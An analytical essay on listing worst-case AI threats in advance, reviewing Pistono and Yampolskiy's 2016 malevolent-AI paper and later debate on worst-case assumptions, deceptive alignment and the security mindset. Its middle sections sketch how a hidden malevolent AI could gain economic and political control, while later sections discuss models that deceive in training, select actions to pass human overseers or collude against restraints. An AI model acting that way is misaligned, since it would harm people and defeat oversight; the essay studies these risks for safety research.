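# Listing worst-case AI threats in advance: the argument, the method and its limits

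## What a threat model is, and the 2016 proposal to make one for malevolent AI

Threat modelling means working out in advance what could harm a system and what the people responsible for the system can do about it. Software engineers do it routinely. Since the 2010s, some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have proposed doing the same for advanced AI. They would list in advance the ways such a system could turn against people, or people could use it against others, and use the list to decide which tests to run and which protections to build. An early and unusually blunt version of the proposal came in May 2016 from Federico Pistono, an independent researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. They took their reasoning and most of their vocabulary from computer security.

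### The vocabulary

A dental practice might have a website for booking appointments. Patients log in with a password and see their own bookings and treatment notes, and the staff see everyone's.

An *asset* is something the practice wants to keep safe. *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, includes applications, equipment and personnel. ASPR, a US government office for health emergencies, has a plainer definition: "Anything that has value to an organization." For the dentist, that means the notes, the calendar and arguably the patients' trust.

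CISA's glossary defines a *threat* as any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, individuals or the nation through an information system. The harm need not be intended, so a tired receptionist deleting next week's calendar is a threat, as is the theft of the treatment notes. Usage varies, and NIST, the US standards body, lists about twenty wordings for *threat*, one of which defines it as the likelihood of a harmful event rather than the event itself. An *attacker* is a party who acts with malicious intent, which includes the thief but not the receptionist.

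A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat become a harm. Suppose the web address of each patient's notes on a dentist's website ends in the patient's number, and the site never checks who is requesting them. Anyone who changes the number can read another patient's notes. Under some of the definitions in NIST's *vulnerability* entry, an actor may "intentionally exploit or accidentally trigger" the weakness. A thief could exploit the dentist's flaw by changing the number on purpose, and a patient could trigger it by mistyping.

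A *safeguard* is a technical or institutional measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. The site can check that the person requesting the notes is the patient they belong to, and it can log who opens them. An institutional safeguard could be a rule that the office manager cancels passwords on the day someone leaves. A *scenario* is a chain of events that leads from a starting condition to a harm. Writing one out can show why the password rule matters. For example, the practice dismisses a receptionist, nobody cancels the password, and a month later the former receptionist logs in from home and copies the notes to sell them.

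A *threat model* is a structured account of what people want to protect, who or what could harm it, by what routes, and under which assumptions. The assumptions are easy to overlook. The dentist probably assumes that the company hosting the website is honest, and if that is wrong, checking patients' logins protects very little. NIST's *threat modeling* entry describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both attack and defence. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners reduce it to four questions, which are what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. One bad habit they name is "Admiration for the Problem", which means analysing a danger without looking for a practical remedy.

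### Misuse, misalignment and malevolence

Now let the practice hand its bookings to an AI assistant. Two quite different things can go wrong.

A fraudster might get the assistant to write to patients in the practice's name and ask for their bank details. This is *misuse*, harm done by people who use an AI system for harmful ends. To prevent it, the practice needs to control who may use the assistant and for what. Or, if the practice tells the assistant to keep the calendar full, the assistant might begin telling patients they are due for check-ups that no dentist has ordered. This is *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intended. Better passwords would not help here, because there is no attacker. The practice has to change what the assistant pursues, or have a person read the messages before they go out.

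Many people who worry about advanced AI worry mainly about misalignment. The physicist Stephen Hawking expressed this view in October 2015, in answers to readers' questions reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*: "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He compared such an AI to an engineer in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill despite having nothing against ants.

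*Malevolent AI*, as Pistono and Yampolskiy use the term, covers both sides of this distinction. It means an AI system whose goals or actions are hostile to people, whether by design or by mistake. A system that does the harm its maker intended is in a sense perfectly aligned with its maker, and belongs under misuse. But a malicious maker can also make mistakes. In *Fighting malevolent AI*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, Yampolskiy uses this point to argue that deliberately dangerous AI is the most dangerous type, because it is just as likely to contain all the accidental faults and its consequences would probably be the worst. This argument is mostly about how bad the outcome would be. Yampolskiy does think deliberate design is a likelier route to dangerous AI than the spontaneous machine rebellion of science fiction, but gives no figure for the likelihood of either.

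### Why security researchers publish attacks

The practice of publishing attacks goes back to cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote on military ciphers, argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. By that standard, hiding the design adds little, and showing how it breaks helps its users. Software makers took longer to accept this. In the 1990s people who had found flaws complained that companies failed to act on private reports, and some began posting the flaws on open mailing lists to force them to act. The usual compromise now is to tell the maker first, allow some time for a repair, and then publish. Penetration testers also now attack systems professionally. CISA describes them as mimicking real-world attacks to find ways around a system's security features, often with the tools that real attackers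 use.

Pistono and Yampolskiy's account of this system stresses publication, while MIT Technology Review's *How to Create a Malevolent Artificial Intelligence*, a report on their paper, stresses restraint. According to the report, security experts spread news of a flaw within their own community "but not beyond", so that they can correct it before the knowledge gets out. Both accounts are right, but they describe different stages, and the order of the stages matters for the analogy with AI. Publishing an attack does good because a repair exists or soon will. The owner of the dentist's website can fix its flaw in an afternoon. It is much less obvious who would fix the flaw behind "an AI might gain political control", or what the fix would be.

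### The gap, and the device of inverting safety advice

In *Unethical Research* (2016), Pistono and Yampolskiy started from the security practice and observed that AI safety had only half of it. Researchers had published hundreds of papers on how to make a safe machine but, as far as the two knew, none on how to design a malevolent one. The existing papers dealt mostly with accidents, such as a poor design decision or a machine without the common sense to interpret its goals, and rarely with people who wanted the machine to do harm. In The Conversation, Yampolskiy compares the missing work to that of a medical researcher who studies how diseases arise and spread in order to fight them. Few people were available to do it. Yampolskiy estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were fully immersed in studying the failures of general-purpose systems.

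The phrase "nothing has been published" overstates a real gap. Pistono and Yampolskiy cite Alexey Turchin's 2015 map of AI failures, which already included systems that hack computers to gain processing power, block rival AI projects, or have goals that include causing suffering. Yampolskiy had also sorted the routes to dangerous AI by cause a few months earlier. But nobody had written at length about who might build dangerous AI on purpose, and Pistono and Yampolskiy list candidates ranging from militaries to doomsday cults.

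They say that early glimpses of such technology were already visible, citing research on robots that lie, a program that bought drugs on a black market, and IBM's question-answering computer Watson, which needed a filter for its swearing. This is thin evidence, because none of the three examples shows anyone building an AI system to hurt people.

The main device of the paper is simple. The literature on AI risk recommends safety measures for any advanced project. Turn each recommendation upside down, and in many cases the result is a recipe for a dangerous system. From this Pistono and Yampolskiy derive four general mistakes, which they think most experts would recognise:

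- connecting a system to public networks at once, without testing it;
- giving it unlimited information, including people's personal data;
- setting it goals that nobody has checked for side effects;
- putting it in charge of critical infrastructure, such as power plants or financial markets.

Inverting safety advice is systematic and takes little effort, and anyone with a list of such advice can repeat it. But it can only reveal dangers that the people who gave the advice had already thought of, a limit that Pistono and Yampolskiy do not discuss. An attacker in computer security looks for the route that the defender missed, which inversion does not do. The four mistakes are also not especially malicious. Pistono and Yampolskiy attribute them to designers who are ill-informed but mean no harm, so the exercise moves from malice back towards the negligence that the earlier literature had covered.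 This is partly deliberate, because they withheld any design details that would help a malicious reader. The paper therefore contains much less than its title suggests.

### Two conditions: no oversight board and closed code

The paper details two of the conditions under which a malevolent AI could arise. One is the absence of an oversight board. Pistono and Yampolskiy imagine a team of experts who read each research proposal and decide whether it concerns ordinary AI or might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can solve problems in any domain. They point to human cloning and biochemical weapons as precedents for restricting research. They doubt that a board could stop an uncontrolled AGI but expect it would at least slow one down. A group with bad intentions would therefore want no such board to exist.

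Pistono and Yampolskiy describe two ways in which the group might get what it wants. It could spread conflicting information until the public believed that experts were divided, much as campaigners have done with evolution and climate change. Or it could persuade a single government, perhaps that of a very small state, to stay out of a treaty that all the major nations had signed. The defenders need every country to join, so the group needs only one to refuse, an asymmetry familiar from security. This is probably the best adversarial reasoning in the paper, but it leaves out something important. Besides permission, an AGI project in a micro-state would need researchers, computers and money, and the paper does not discuss how hard those would be to get.

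The other condition is closed source code, meaning software whose inner workings the owner keeps secret. Pistono and Yampolskiy make two arguments against it without separating them. The first is that closed software is less secure. They cite security experts and Kerckhoffs' principle for this, and note that intelligence agencies have tampered with commercial products, sometimes without the makers' knowledge. The second is that a group working on a malevolent AI in secret would escape screening, protected by copyright, trade secrecy or an appeal to national security. They call the existence of non-free software a danger to humanity and therefore unethical, but concede that a global ban is extremely unlikely.

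Kerckhoffs's principle deals with outsiders who break into a system whose owner is honest. It offers little help when the owner is the enemy, and then only the argument about hidden builders applies. But a group that intends harm will not publish its code just because publishing is the custom, and open development by everyone else would not expose the group.

Pistono and Yampolskiy concede that if developers release AI code to everyone, people who could never have written it may be able to turn a safe product into a malevolent one, and that it is unclear how to prevent this. They still lean towards openness because more people have historically wanted to fix software than to abuse it, but they add that criminals and terrorists often find new weaknesses despite great defensive efforts. The concession weakens their claim that closed code favours malevolent AI, and by more than they seem to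 acknowledge. Closed code helps a capable group that wants to work unseen, while open code helps a less capable one that needs someone else's work. Which risk is greater is an empirical question, and the paper has no data on it.

Pistono and Yampolskiy nonetheless welcomed OpenAI, then a newly announced non-profit company with pledges of more than $1 billion, as "a promising step in the right direction", although they thought it too early to be sure. OpenAI's founders were also arguing for openness. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview in which Elon Musk preferred many AIs to a few and Sam Altman wanted the technology "freely available to everyone". Altman expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence one day, and he answered the worry about this by saying it would be open source. Pistono and Yampolskiy's caveat fully applies to that answer.

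### What a malevolent AI might do to society

The first half of the paper covers people who want to build a malevolent AI, or to stop others from preventing it, and the second half covers the AI itself, which plans for the long term and works to stay hidden. Pistono and Yampolskiy consider its effects in four areas.

The 2016 paper's longest discussion concerns the economy. It cites estimates that automation could take 47% of jobs in the United States and an average of 54% across the European Union, and predicts that governments will respond late and in different ways. A malevolent AI could exploit this disarray by selling its labour to companies for almost nothing. Once enough companies depended on it, the AI would have leverage over food markets, power, transport and finance. It could also hide its control of a large company, because employees need not know who controls it. The paper suggests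 that a network of companies controlled this way could dominate the market within a decade or less.

In politics, they expect the AI to spread false information and keep governments suspicious of one another, so that states blame terrorists or rivals and weaken themselves. The more unencrypted personal data it can reach, the better it can judge people's reactions. It could also influence legislation without using force. They cite the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who studies money in American politics, for the claim that 0.05% of the US population can consistently pass laws against the will of the majority, and they infer that lobbying would be the cheapest way to power. They think military attack is unlikely unless everything else fails, because people would notice an army and have time to organise. As last resorts, they mention existing weapons stockpiles and an engineered disease.

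The four sketches share a reasonable idea, that a capable adversary would exploit weaknesses institutions already have and avoid being noticed. As threat modelling, however, they are incomplete. The job figures describe how exposed occupations are to automation of any kind and have no bearing on whether a malevolent AI will exist. Each scenario also starts with a system already clever enough to carry it out. The sketches don't explain how a human maker with limited aims, such as a company that wants a monopoly, would end up with an AI that wants to rule or destroy everyone. That step may matter most to a defender, because it is where intervention would still be possible. The conclusion reopens the question of who is in charge by stating that the damage depends on "whose bidding the system is doing".

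### The ranking and its last item

The paper ends with ten things that a malevolent superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, may attempt. Pistono and Yampolskiy order them from least to most undesirable and call the order subjective. In summary, the system might:

1. seize resources such as money, land, water or computer hardware, and monopolise them;
2. take political control of governments, corporations and other bodies;
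3. reveal information hazards, that is, true information whose spread creates a risk;
4. set up total surveillance, extending even to thoughts;
5. force everyone to accept a brain implant through which it can override them;
6. enslave humankind;
7. torture people, perhaps endlessly by means of simulated copies;
8. kill the whole species;
9. destroy or irreversibly change the planet, much of the solar system or the universe;
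10. do something that nobody has yet imagined, under the heading "Unknown Unknowns".

The list ranks outcomes only by how bad they would be. A risk analysis, as CISA defines it, also determines how probable each event is and which additional safeguards would reduce its impact. Without probabilities, readers can't use the ranking to decide which threat to address first. Its order is also questionable in places. Pistono and Yampolskiy call extinction "arguably the worst option for humans" because nobody can undo it, but they put two items after it. A reader who thinks endless torture, the seventh item, is worse than death would move it below extinction.

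Unlike the other nine items, the tenth describes no outcome. It admits that the list is incomplete, because a superintelligence could invent dangers that people cannot predict. This admission is honest and fits an earlier remark that there are too many ways of building hazardous software to review exhaustively. But it does not justify placing the item at the far end of the scale, since dangers that nobody has imagined could be mild as well as terrible. The item is also hard to use in practice, because an engineer can write a test for an AI system that seizes computer hardware but not for a danger that nobody has described. At most, a defender can add general safeguards, such as limits on what any system may reach, and hope that they cover some of what the list missed. In the shorter list of six outcomes in The Conversation, Yampolskiy moved the unknown dangers from the ranking to a closing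 remark, where they fit better.

The paper is short and speculative, and it contains no experiment or other test that its claims could have failed. It answers at length the Threat Modeling Manifesto's question of what can go wrong, but deals less well with the other three. It names no particular system to protect, its proposed remedies are mainly an oversight board and open code, the second of which it partly withdraws, and it has no way of checking whether the work was good enough. These gaps are partly excusable, because general AI did not exist in 2016 and nobody could have drawn a diagram of it.

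The demand itself survives the criticism. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (the co-author seems to be a joke about Microsoft's spelling software), restated it more sharply than the original, saying that a safety mechanism that cannot resist malevolent people is not a functional safety mechanism. That seems right, at least for any system that strangers can use or steal, and accepting it doesn't require believing any of the ten outcomes. They also raised a problem with the security analogy. Computer security aims to reduce the number of successful attacks, but they argue that a single successful attack involving a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery. The aim therefore has to be zero, which they think no security system can achieve. The exchange between hackers and defenders that the original proposal uses as a model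 depends on defenders surviving the attacks they learn from.

### How the press received it

The paper got a lot of attention for such a short paper. In *I am Federico Pistono, AI researcher*, a post on the blogging site Steem, Pistono mentioned coverage in MIT Technology Review and New Scientist and announced a public question session on Reddit for 6 June. MIT Technology Review took the key point to be that malevolent AI is most likely to emerge only in certain environments, and predicted that the conclusions would make uncomfortable reading for "one or two companies". It also reported that Musk, a backer of OpenAI, had partly funded Yampolskiy's work, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Musk for the funding. The connection is relevant to the praise for OpenAI, though it does not refute anything.

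Other outlets simplified the paper. *New research paper explains how to create a malevolent AI* (2016), a trade-press report in SiliconANGLE, reports that closed code could be riskier than open code but omits the researchers' doubts about open code. It also presents sentences from the paper as remarks made to MIT Technology Review. The World Economic Forum republished Yampolskiy's article from The Conversation under the headline "These researchers are deliberately designing a malevolent AI machine", although the paper contains no design and the researchers were not working on one.

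The most substantial response came from Kelsey Atherton, a military technology journalist, in Popular Science's *Researchers Try To Preemptively Imagine The Worst Things A.I. Could Do*. Atherton accepted the motive, that it is better to find a threat through peaceful research than to meet it first in an attack. But Atherton saw propaganda, bought legislatures, nuclear stockpiles and engineered diseases as things humans had already done or threatened to do to one another, and concluded that people have nothing to fear from machines that they should not already fear from themselves. This is a fair comment on the four social effects, since Pistono and Yampolskiy based them on human precedents. It is less fair to the later items on the ranking, some of which have no precedent, and it overlooks the possibility that an old kind of harm becomes a new problem when a machine can do it in many countries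 at once.

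## Why prepare for the worst case, and when that is the wrong assumption

Pistono and Yampolskiy argued that AI safety should list threats in advance, mainly by analogy with computer security, which already does so. The reasoning behind the analogy needs four premises: some harms leave nobody in a position to learn from them, safeguards take time to build, engineers can test a safeguard only against a threat that someone has stated, and attackers will look for gaps whether or not defenders do. If all four hold, waiting for the first disaster and then fixing its cause is a bad plan. Each premise holds in some cases but not in all.

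### Harms that nobody can learn from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the point about unlearnable harms for years. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that people will have to align a dangerous AI system on the "first critical try", meaning the first time that a failure would be fatal. His complaint was that simple, sturdy solutions in a field tend to arrive decades late, not that the problem is impossible. For most of their early history, neural networks relied on a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid, until researchers discovered that a far simpler one worked much better. He expects everyone to be using similarly fragile methods on the critical try.

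His *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026) uses space probes as the comparison. NASA launched the $813 million Mars Observer in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers had learned a great deal from earlier probes and could test parts in a vacuum chamber, but they still knew slightly too little because they could not reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground.

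The fact that a failure would be final is, on its own, a weak reason to prepare for the worst case. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, points out in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the bottle could contain deadly poison. A drinker who was poisoned couldn't learn from the mistake, but people drink anyway because poison is so unlikely. The argument for preparing therefore also needs an estimate of how likely the failure is. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in settings that are less dangerous but similar enough.

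The dispute is about whether weaker AI systems are similar enough to stronger ones. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post quote two researchers who are fairly hopeful. Paul Christiano expects to "learn a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error", and Sam Marks thinks AI systems may start to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to correct them. Yudkowsky does not deny that developers can learn something from weak systems, but he doubts that they can learn enough. Space probes cannot settle this, because engineers would have to study AI systems to measure how much carries over from one to the next.

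People may also have some control over whether a critical try ever comes. Carlsmith ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability of AI systems to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Keeping the rest of the world strong enough could stop any single AI system from gaining that ability. Stopping a group of AI systems from gaining it together is harder, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others, and the systems meant to restrain the others might join them.

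Most entries on a realistic threat list fall far short of this. If a fraudster uses a dental practice's AI assistant to collect bank details, the practice suffers, apologises and changes its procedures. Listing such threats in advance may still be worthwhile, but only because preventing the harm costs less than repairing it.

### Time, tests and attackers

MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue that Yudkowsky published in November 2017, argues most fully that safeguards take time. Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to trade goods in poor countries. The company plans to think about security once it has a working prototype. Coral, a security professional, objects strongly that nobody can add security at the end, because every part an attacker can reach has to be robust, and so does everything those parts interact with. She estimates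 that building the system securely would take two extra years or 50% more development time, whichever is less, and calls that an optimistic lower bound.

The figure comes from a character in a story and has no data behind it, but its direction is hard to dispute. Given equal tools and skill, a team that finds a quick way to do something carefully can always go faster by leaving out the checks.

Amber has a good objection, which is that a security plan for a product that does not exist yet would surely turn out wrong. Coral replies that business plans turn out wrong too, and founders still need them, because a written plan shows which beliefs to test first and when one of them has failed. This is probably the best defence of an early threat list. The list can be useful even if most of its entries are mistaken, as long as somebody revises it.

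Coral also says that worst-case planning wastes money when a product is offline, has few users, handles no money, holds no valuable data and cannot injure anyone. The makers of such a product do better to fix bugs as they appear.

To test a safeguard, an engineer has to assume what an attacker can do, but doesn't need to know how the attacker would do it. For example, the engineer can assume that an intruder has already read every file on a computer, which covers routes that nobody has thought of. A long list of specific attacks is less reliable, because a defence can stop every attack on the list and still fail against an attacker who studies how it works. Developers of language models have seen this repeatedly with jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training.

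In cases of misuse, attackers will clearly search for weaknesses whether or not anyone lists them. Criminals were looking for holes in software long before anyone published lists of them. Misalignment starts with no attacker, only a training process and people who may have specified the wrong thing. The main dispute about the security analogy is whether that process should be treated with the same suspicion as a human attacker.

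### Two meanings of "worst case"

The phrase "worst case" can refer to an outcome or to an assumption, and writers on AI safety use it for both.

*An introduction to worst-case AI safety* defines its subject as technical work to prevent s-risks, which are futures that contain suffering on an astronomical scale. An AI system might cause suffering as a means to some other goal, or two systems might come into conflict and one might threaten something terrible to extort the other. The case for this work rests partly on a moral view that gives priority to preventing severe suffering. It also rests on practical arguments. Avoiding one class of terrible outcomes is a less ambitious goal than getting an AI system to pursue human values in full. The work is also likely to stay neglected, because customers will pay for a system that does what they want but have little reason to pay for precautions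 against s-risks. These arguments do not imply that such outcomes are likely.

A pessimistic assumption is a design tool, and its use does not depend on how much is at stake. Someone who encrypts a shopping list on the assumption that a spy reads every message is making a worst-case assumption about something unimportant, while someone who works on s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale) can use realistic estimates throughout. Pistono and Yampolskiy's worst-case list ranked ten outcomes by how bad they would be, but it did not help engineers decide which assumptions to make.

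In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris lists six distinct reasons for assuming the worst, which he thought people kept mixing up. The clearest difference between them is how a person relying on each one can respond when someone calls a scenario far-fetched.

### When something selects for failure

Suppose ten clever people check every action that a misaligned AI system proposes. The system looks for an action that serves its own goals and that they will approve, and Shlegeris expects it to find one.

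MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), the first of Yudkowsky's two dialogues, considers a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and so has about 10^2400 possible inputs. Suppose 10^100 of them make it misbehave. Someone who tries a billion random inputs per second should expect to wait about 10^2291 seconds for the first misbehaviour, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program might find a bad input without much trouble.

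When an AI system is optimising against its safeguards, designers are justified in the most demanding kind of pessimism. Closing nine routes out of ten achieves little, because the system will take the tenth, so designers have to look for safeguards they can argue are close to infallible. If a critic calls a threat far-fetched, designers can reply that the harmful action is strange among all possible actions, but that a powerful process is selecting for actions like it. The critic then has to show that no such process exists, that the harmful actions do not exist, or that they are too hard to find.

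Another reason for pessimism is that most of the available options are bad, even though nothing is seeking out the bad ones. Shlegeris's example comes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, who argued that there are more paths to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training for the sake of some other goal, than to robust alignment. Developers train models by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers in small steps to improve its score. This procedure does not select for harmful models, so if half of the models it might produce were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. A bad kind of model matters only in proportion to how common it is. The reply to someone who calls a threat far-fetched is therefore to disagree and argue about how common such models are.

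Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticise the usual way of estimating that distribution. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they parody it with a case from ordinary machine learning. Researchers trained a network on 992 addition problems out of the 100 million possible pairs of four-digit numbers. There are vastly many ways to answer the remaining problems, and nearly all of them get most of the answers wrong. If more numerous meant more probable, the network should have memorised its 992 answers and failed at everything else, but such networks generalise.

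Networks that do well on the training examples and badly on new ones do exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some. These networks scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gives 50%. They lay close to the network that ordinary training had found, which scored 98.5%.

This is strong evidence against turning a count into a probability, but the title claims more than the parody shows. Carlsmith, whose earlier report on scheming was the target, also holds a looser version of the argument, on which scheming deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Belrose and Pope answer that this version would also have predicted failure at addition. That is true, but researchers could correct that prediction by testing the network on new problems. A model hiding its goals would pass a similar test, as would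 an honest one, so researchers would learn less from the result. The fair conclusion is that nobody knows the distribution and that counting will not reveal it.

### Pessimism as a design choice

Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, though they don't believe it. They do so because the assumption is simple and because a method that keeps messages private in that case will also work in any easier one. If they can't find such a method, they know that someone must keep eavesdroppers out another way.

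Shlegeris sees the same habit in AI safety. Researchers working on one training method expect to have some tools for reading a model's internal workings, but they assume they have none because they want the method to be an alternative to those tools. For much the same reason, Christiano rejects any safety technique if he can tell a plausible story of how it would fail.

A designer who reasons this way can grant that the scenario is surprisingly bad and still want to solve it, since the solution would work whatever the facts turn out to be. But the designer has to drop the assumption if it makes the problem impossible. This happens often in machine learning, where no model can predict well on data that an opponent chooses without restriction. It is usually sensible to be pessimistic about one feature of the situation, such as who can read the messages, and realistic about the others. Choosing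 that feature takes judgement and is harder than the cryptographers' example suggests.

### Where extra effort counts most

A person may also plan for bad situations because work does more good there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success, p, depends on x, the amount of safety progress minus the difficulty of the problem, along what mathematicians call a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

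The curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Its slope, the gain in p from a little more progress, is p(1 − p). At p = 50% the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and at p = 1% it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A little more progress therefore raises p about 25 times as much when the odds are even as when the chance of success is 1%. The slope at p = 99% is also 0.0099, so the same comparison holds when success is almost certain.

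On the curve, a given amount of progress multiplies a project's odds of success by the same factor wherever the project starts. In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral guesses that polite advice might quintuple the drone company's chances, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against. Both round to 0.0%. The table applies the same fivefold improvement to other starting odds.

| Chance of success before | Chance after the odds improve fivefold | Gain in percentage points |
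|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.8% | 3.8 |
| 15% | 46.9% | 31.9 |
| 50% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 |
| 99% | 99.8% | 0.8 |

With an improvement this large, the advantage of starting at 50% rather than 1% shrinks from about 25 times to about 9 times, because the work moves a project that starts at 1% closer to the steep part of the curve.

The logistic curve implies that which situations a researcher should work on depends on how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance well below 50% should work on situations that are worse than expected, because the odds there are closer to even. For the same reason, someone who puts it well above 50% should work on situations that are better than expected. Either choice can make sense even if the chosen scenario is unlikely, because that is where the researcher's work makes the most difference.

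The scenario must also be likely enough to justify preparing for it. Imagine someone who thinks that the world is either easy, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, or hard, with a 50% chance. Working on the hard world is 25 times as valuable if that world is the real one. It is the better bet overall only if the hard world has a probability of at least about 4%, because below that the factor of 25 doesn't make up for the chance that the work is irrelevant. If everybody follows the formula, the even-odds scenarios also become crowded, which makes the neglected ones more attractive. The formula assumes that the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe follows a logistic curve, which is convenient but which nobody has shown. Without that assumption, the argument supports only the weaker claim that effort tends to be wasted on projects that are nearly hopeless or nearly safe.

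### Many small risks, and plans that are too hopeful

Shlegeris does not think it very likely that a terrorist will join the team that labels training data and use the job to poison an AI system. But he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and that it is worth some people's time to prevent them. He calls this "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will.

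He gives no probabilities, but if each of the hundred had an independent 0.1% chance of happening, the chance that none happened would be 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. The chance of at least one would therefore be about 9.5%, so risks that are negligible individually can add up to a serious one.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all hundred failures had the same cause, such as careless management, and always happened together, the chance of any failure would be only 0.1%. If no two could happen together, it would be 10%. A long list of scenarios can therefore badly overstate the danger when the entries are versions of one another, and anyone who adds up small risks should first check for duplicates.

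Removing half of the hundred independent failures roughly halves the total risk, from 9.5% to about 4.9%. Against an adversary who can choose among the remaining failures, the same work might achieve almost nothing. A team that treats an adversary as a set of independent accidents will therefore stop too early, while one that makes the opposite mistake will spend too much trying to remove every failure. If a critic says that one of these accidents is far-fetched, the team can agree that it probably won't happen and point out that removing it takes little effort.

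The last reason on Shlegeris's list, which he credits to his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that people's plans are usually too optimistic. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen gives an example of expert overconfidence in *Which Future?* (2026). The designers of Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear bomb test in 1954, expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people, though the number is disputed, and seriously exposed more than a thousand others to radiation.

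People tend to be optimistic, which is a reason to trust everyone's confidence somewhat less. It is not evidence for any particular scenario, and a single famous accident can't show how much less to trust that confidence. Shlegeris doesn't answer the objection that a scenario is far-fetched here. The natural reply is to ask how often similar plans have gone as expected.

Mary Phuong, another AI safety researcher, proposed a simpler division, which Shlegeris includes at the end. She separates situations where things really will go badly, so it is right to expect that, from situations where it is useful to focus on the possibility that they will. The first category includes being optimised against, choosing from mostly bad options and making hopeful plans. The second includes the cryptographer's assumption and the logistic curve, which are compatible with thinking that everything will probably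 be fine. Murphyjitsu belongs to both, since the total risk is a belief and the decision to work on a single unlikely item is a matter of focus.

People go wrong when they start to believe an assumption that was meant to focus their work. A team adopts a frightening assumption because it is useful for design and puts it in a threat list, and a few years later someone cites the list as a forecast. To prevent this, the team can note beside each entry which of Phuong's questions it answers.

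### The security mindset

Much of the enthusiasm for worst-case thinking in AI safety comes from the "security mindset", a phrase that the security expert Bruce Schneier championed. *Security Mindset*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his example of SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier's first thought was to paint it on someone else's valuables and call the police.

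In MIRI's first dialogue, Yudkowsky treats this sort of cleverness as the easy part. He calls imagining attacks and blocking them "ordinary paranoia". The harder skill is to make a system's safety depend on fewer assumptions. An ordinarily paranoid programmer who worries about the theft of a password file hides the file, encrypts it, and hides the key elsewhere. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an intruder may be able to make it do so. Someone with the security mindset has the computer store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can check a login against but cannot turn back into the password. An intruder who reads the whole file still cannot log in with what it contains.

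Yudkowsky applies this to AI by describing a conversation about measuring how fast a system improves itself overnight. The other person thought very fast improvement was unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that nobody should have to guess. The system should instead suspend itself once it has improved by more than a set amount, and wait for a programmer's approval. Similarly, operators should permit only approved methods instead of trying to forbid every dangerous one.

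This is somewhat awkward for anyone who compiles threat lists, because blocking listed attacks one at a time is ordinary paranoia. But Yudkowsky considers adversarial thinking mandatory, and a list can serve the deeper purpose if readers ask which assumption each attack breaks and whether the system could do without that assumption. This works well for passwords, which can be stored as one-way hashes, but nobody has yet found an equivalent for an AI system's goals. Until somebody does, much of AI safety will consist of doing ordinary paranoia well.

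### The objection that training is not an attacker

Pope objected to the whole comparison with computer security in 2023. He argued that attackers adapt, so a computer defence that stops 99% of new attacks today will soon stop almost none. Gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a training technique, so a technique that produces an AI system with acceptable values 99% of the time will keep doing so. Pope granted that some users attack deployed models, and that a misaligned AI system would be an adversary if one existed. But he argued that such a system cannot sabotage the training meant to prevent it, because it does not exist yet.

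Pope also doubted that perfect robustness is necessary. Torture or starvation could make almost any decent person behave badly, and people cope by avoiding such conditions. An AI system with decent values might likewise avoid inputs that would corrupt it.

Much of this is right, and Shlegeris had drawn nearly the same distinction two years earlier, between a misaligned AI system, which would work against its makers, and the training procedure, which would not. But a process can do damage without malice. "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part," Coral says in MIRI's first dialogue, and modern training involves a lot of optimisation.

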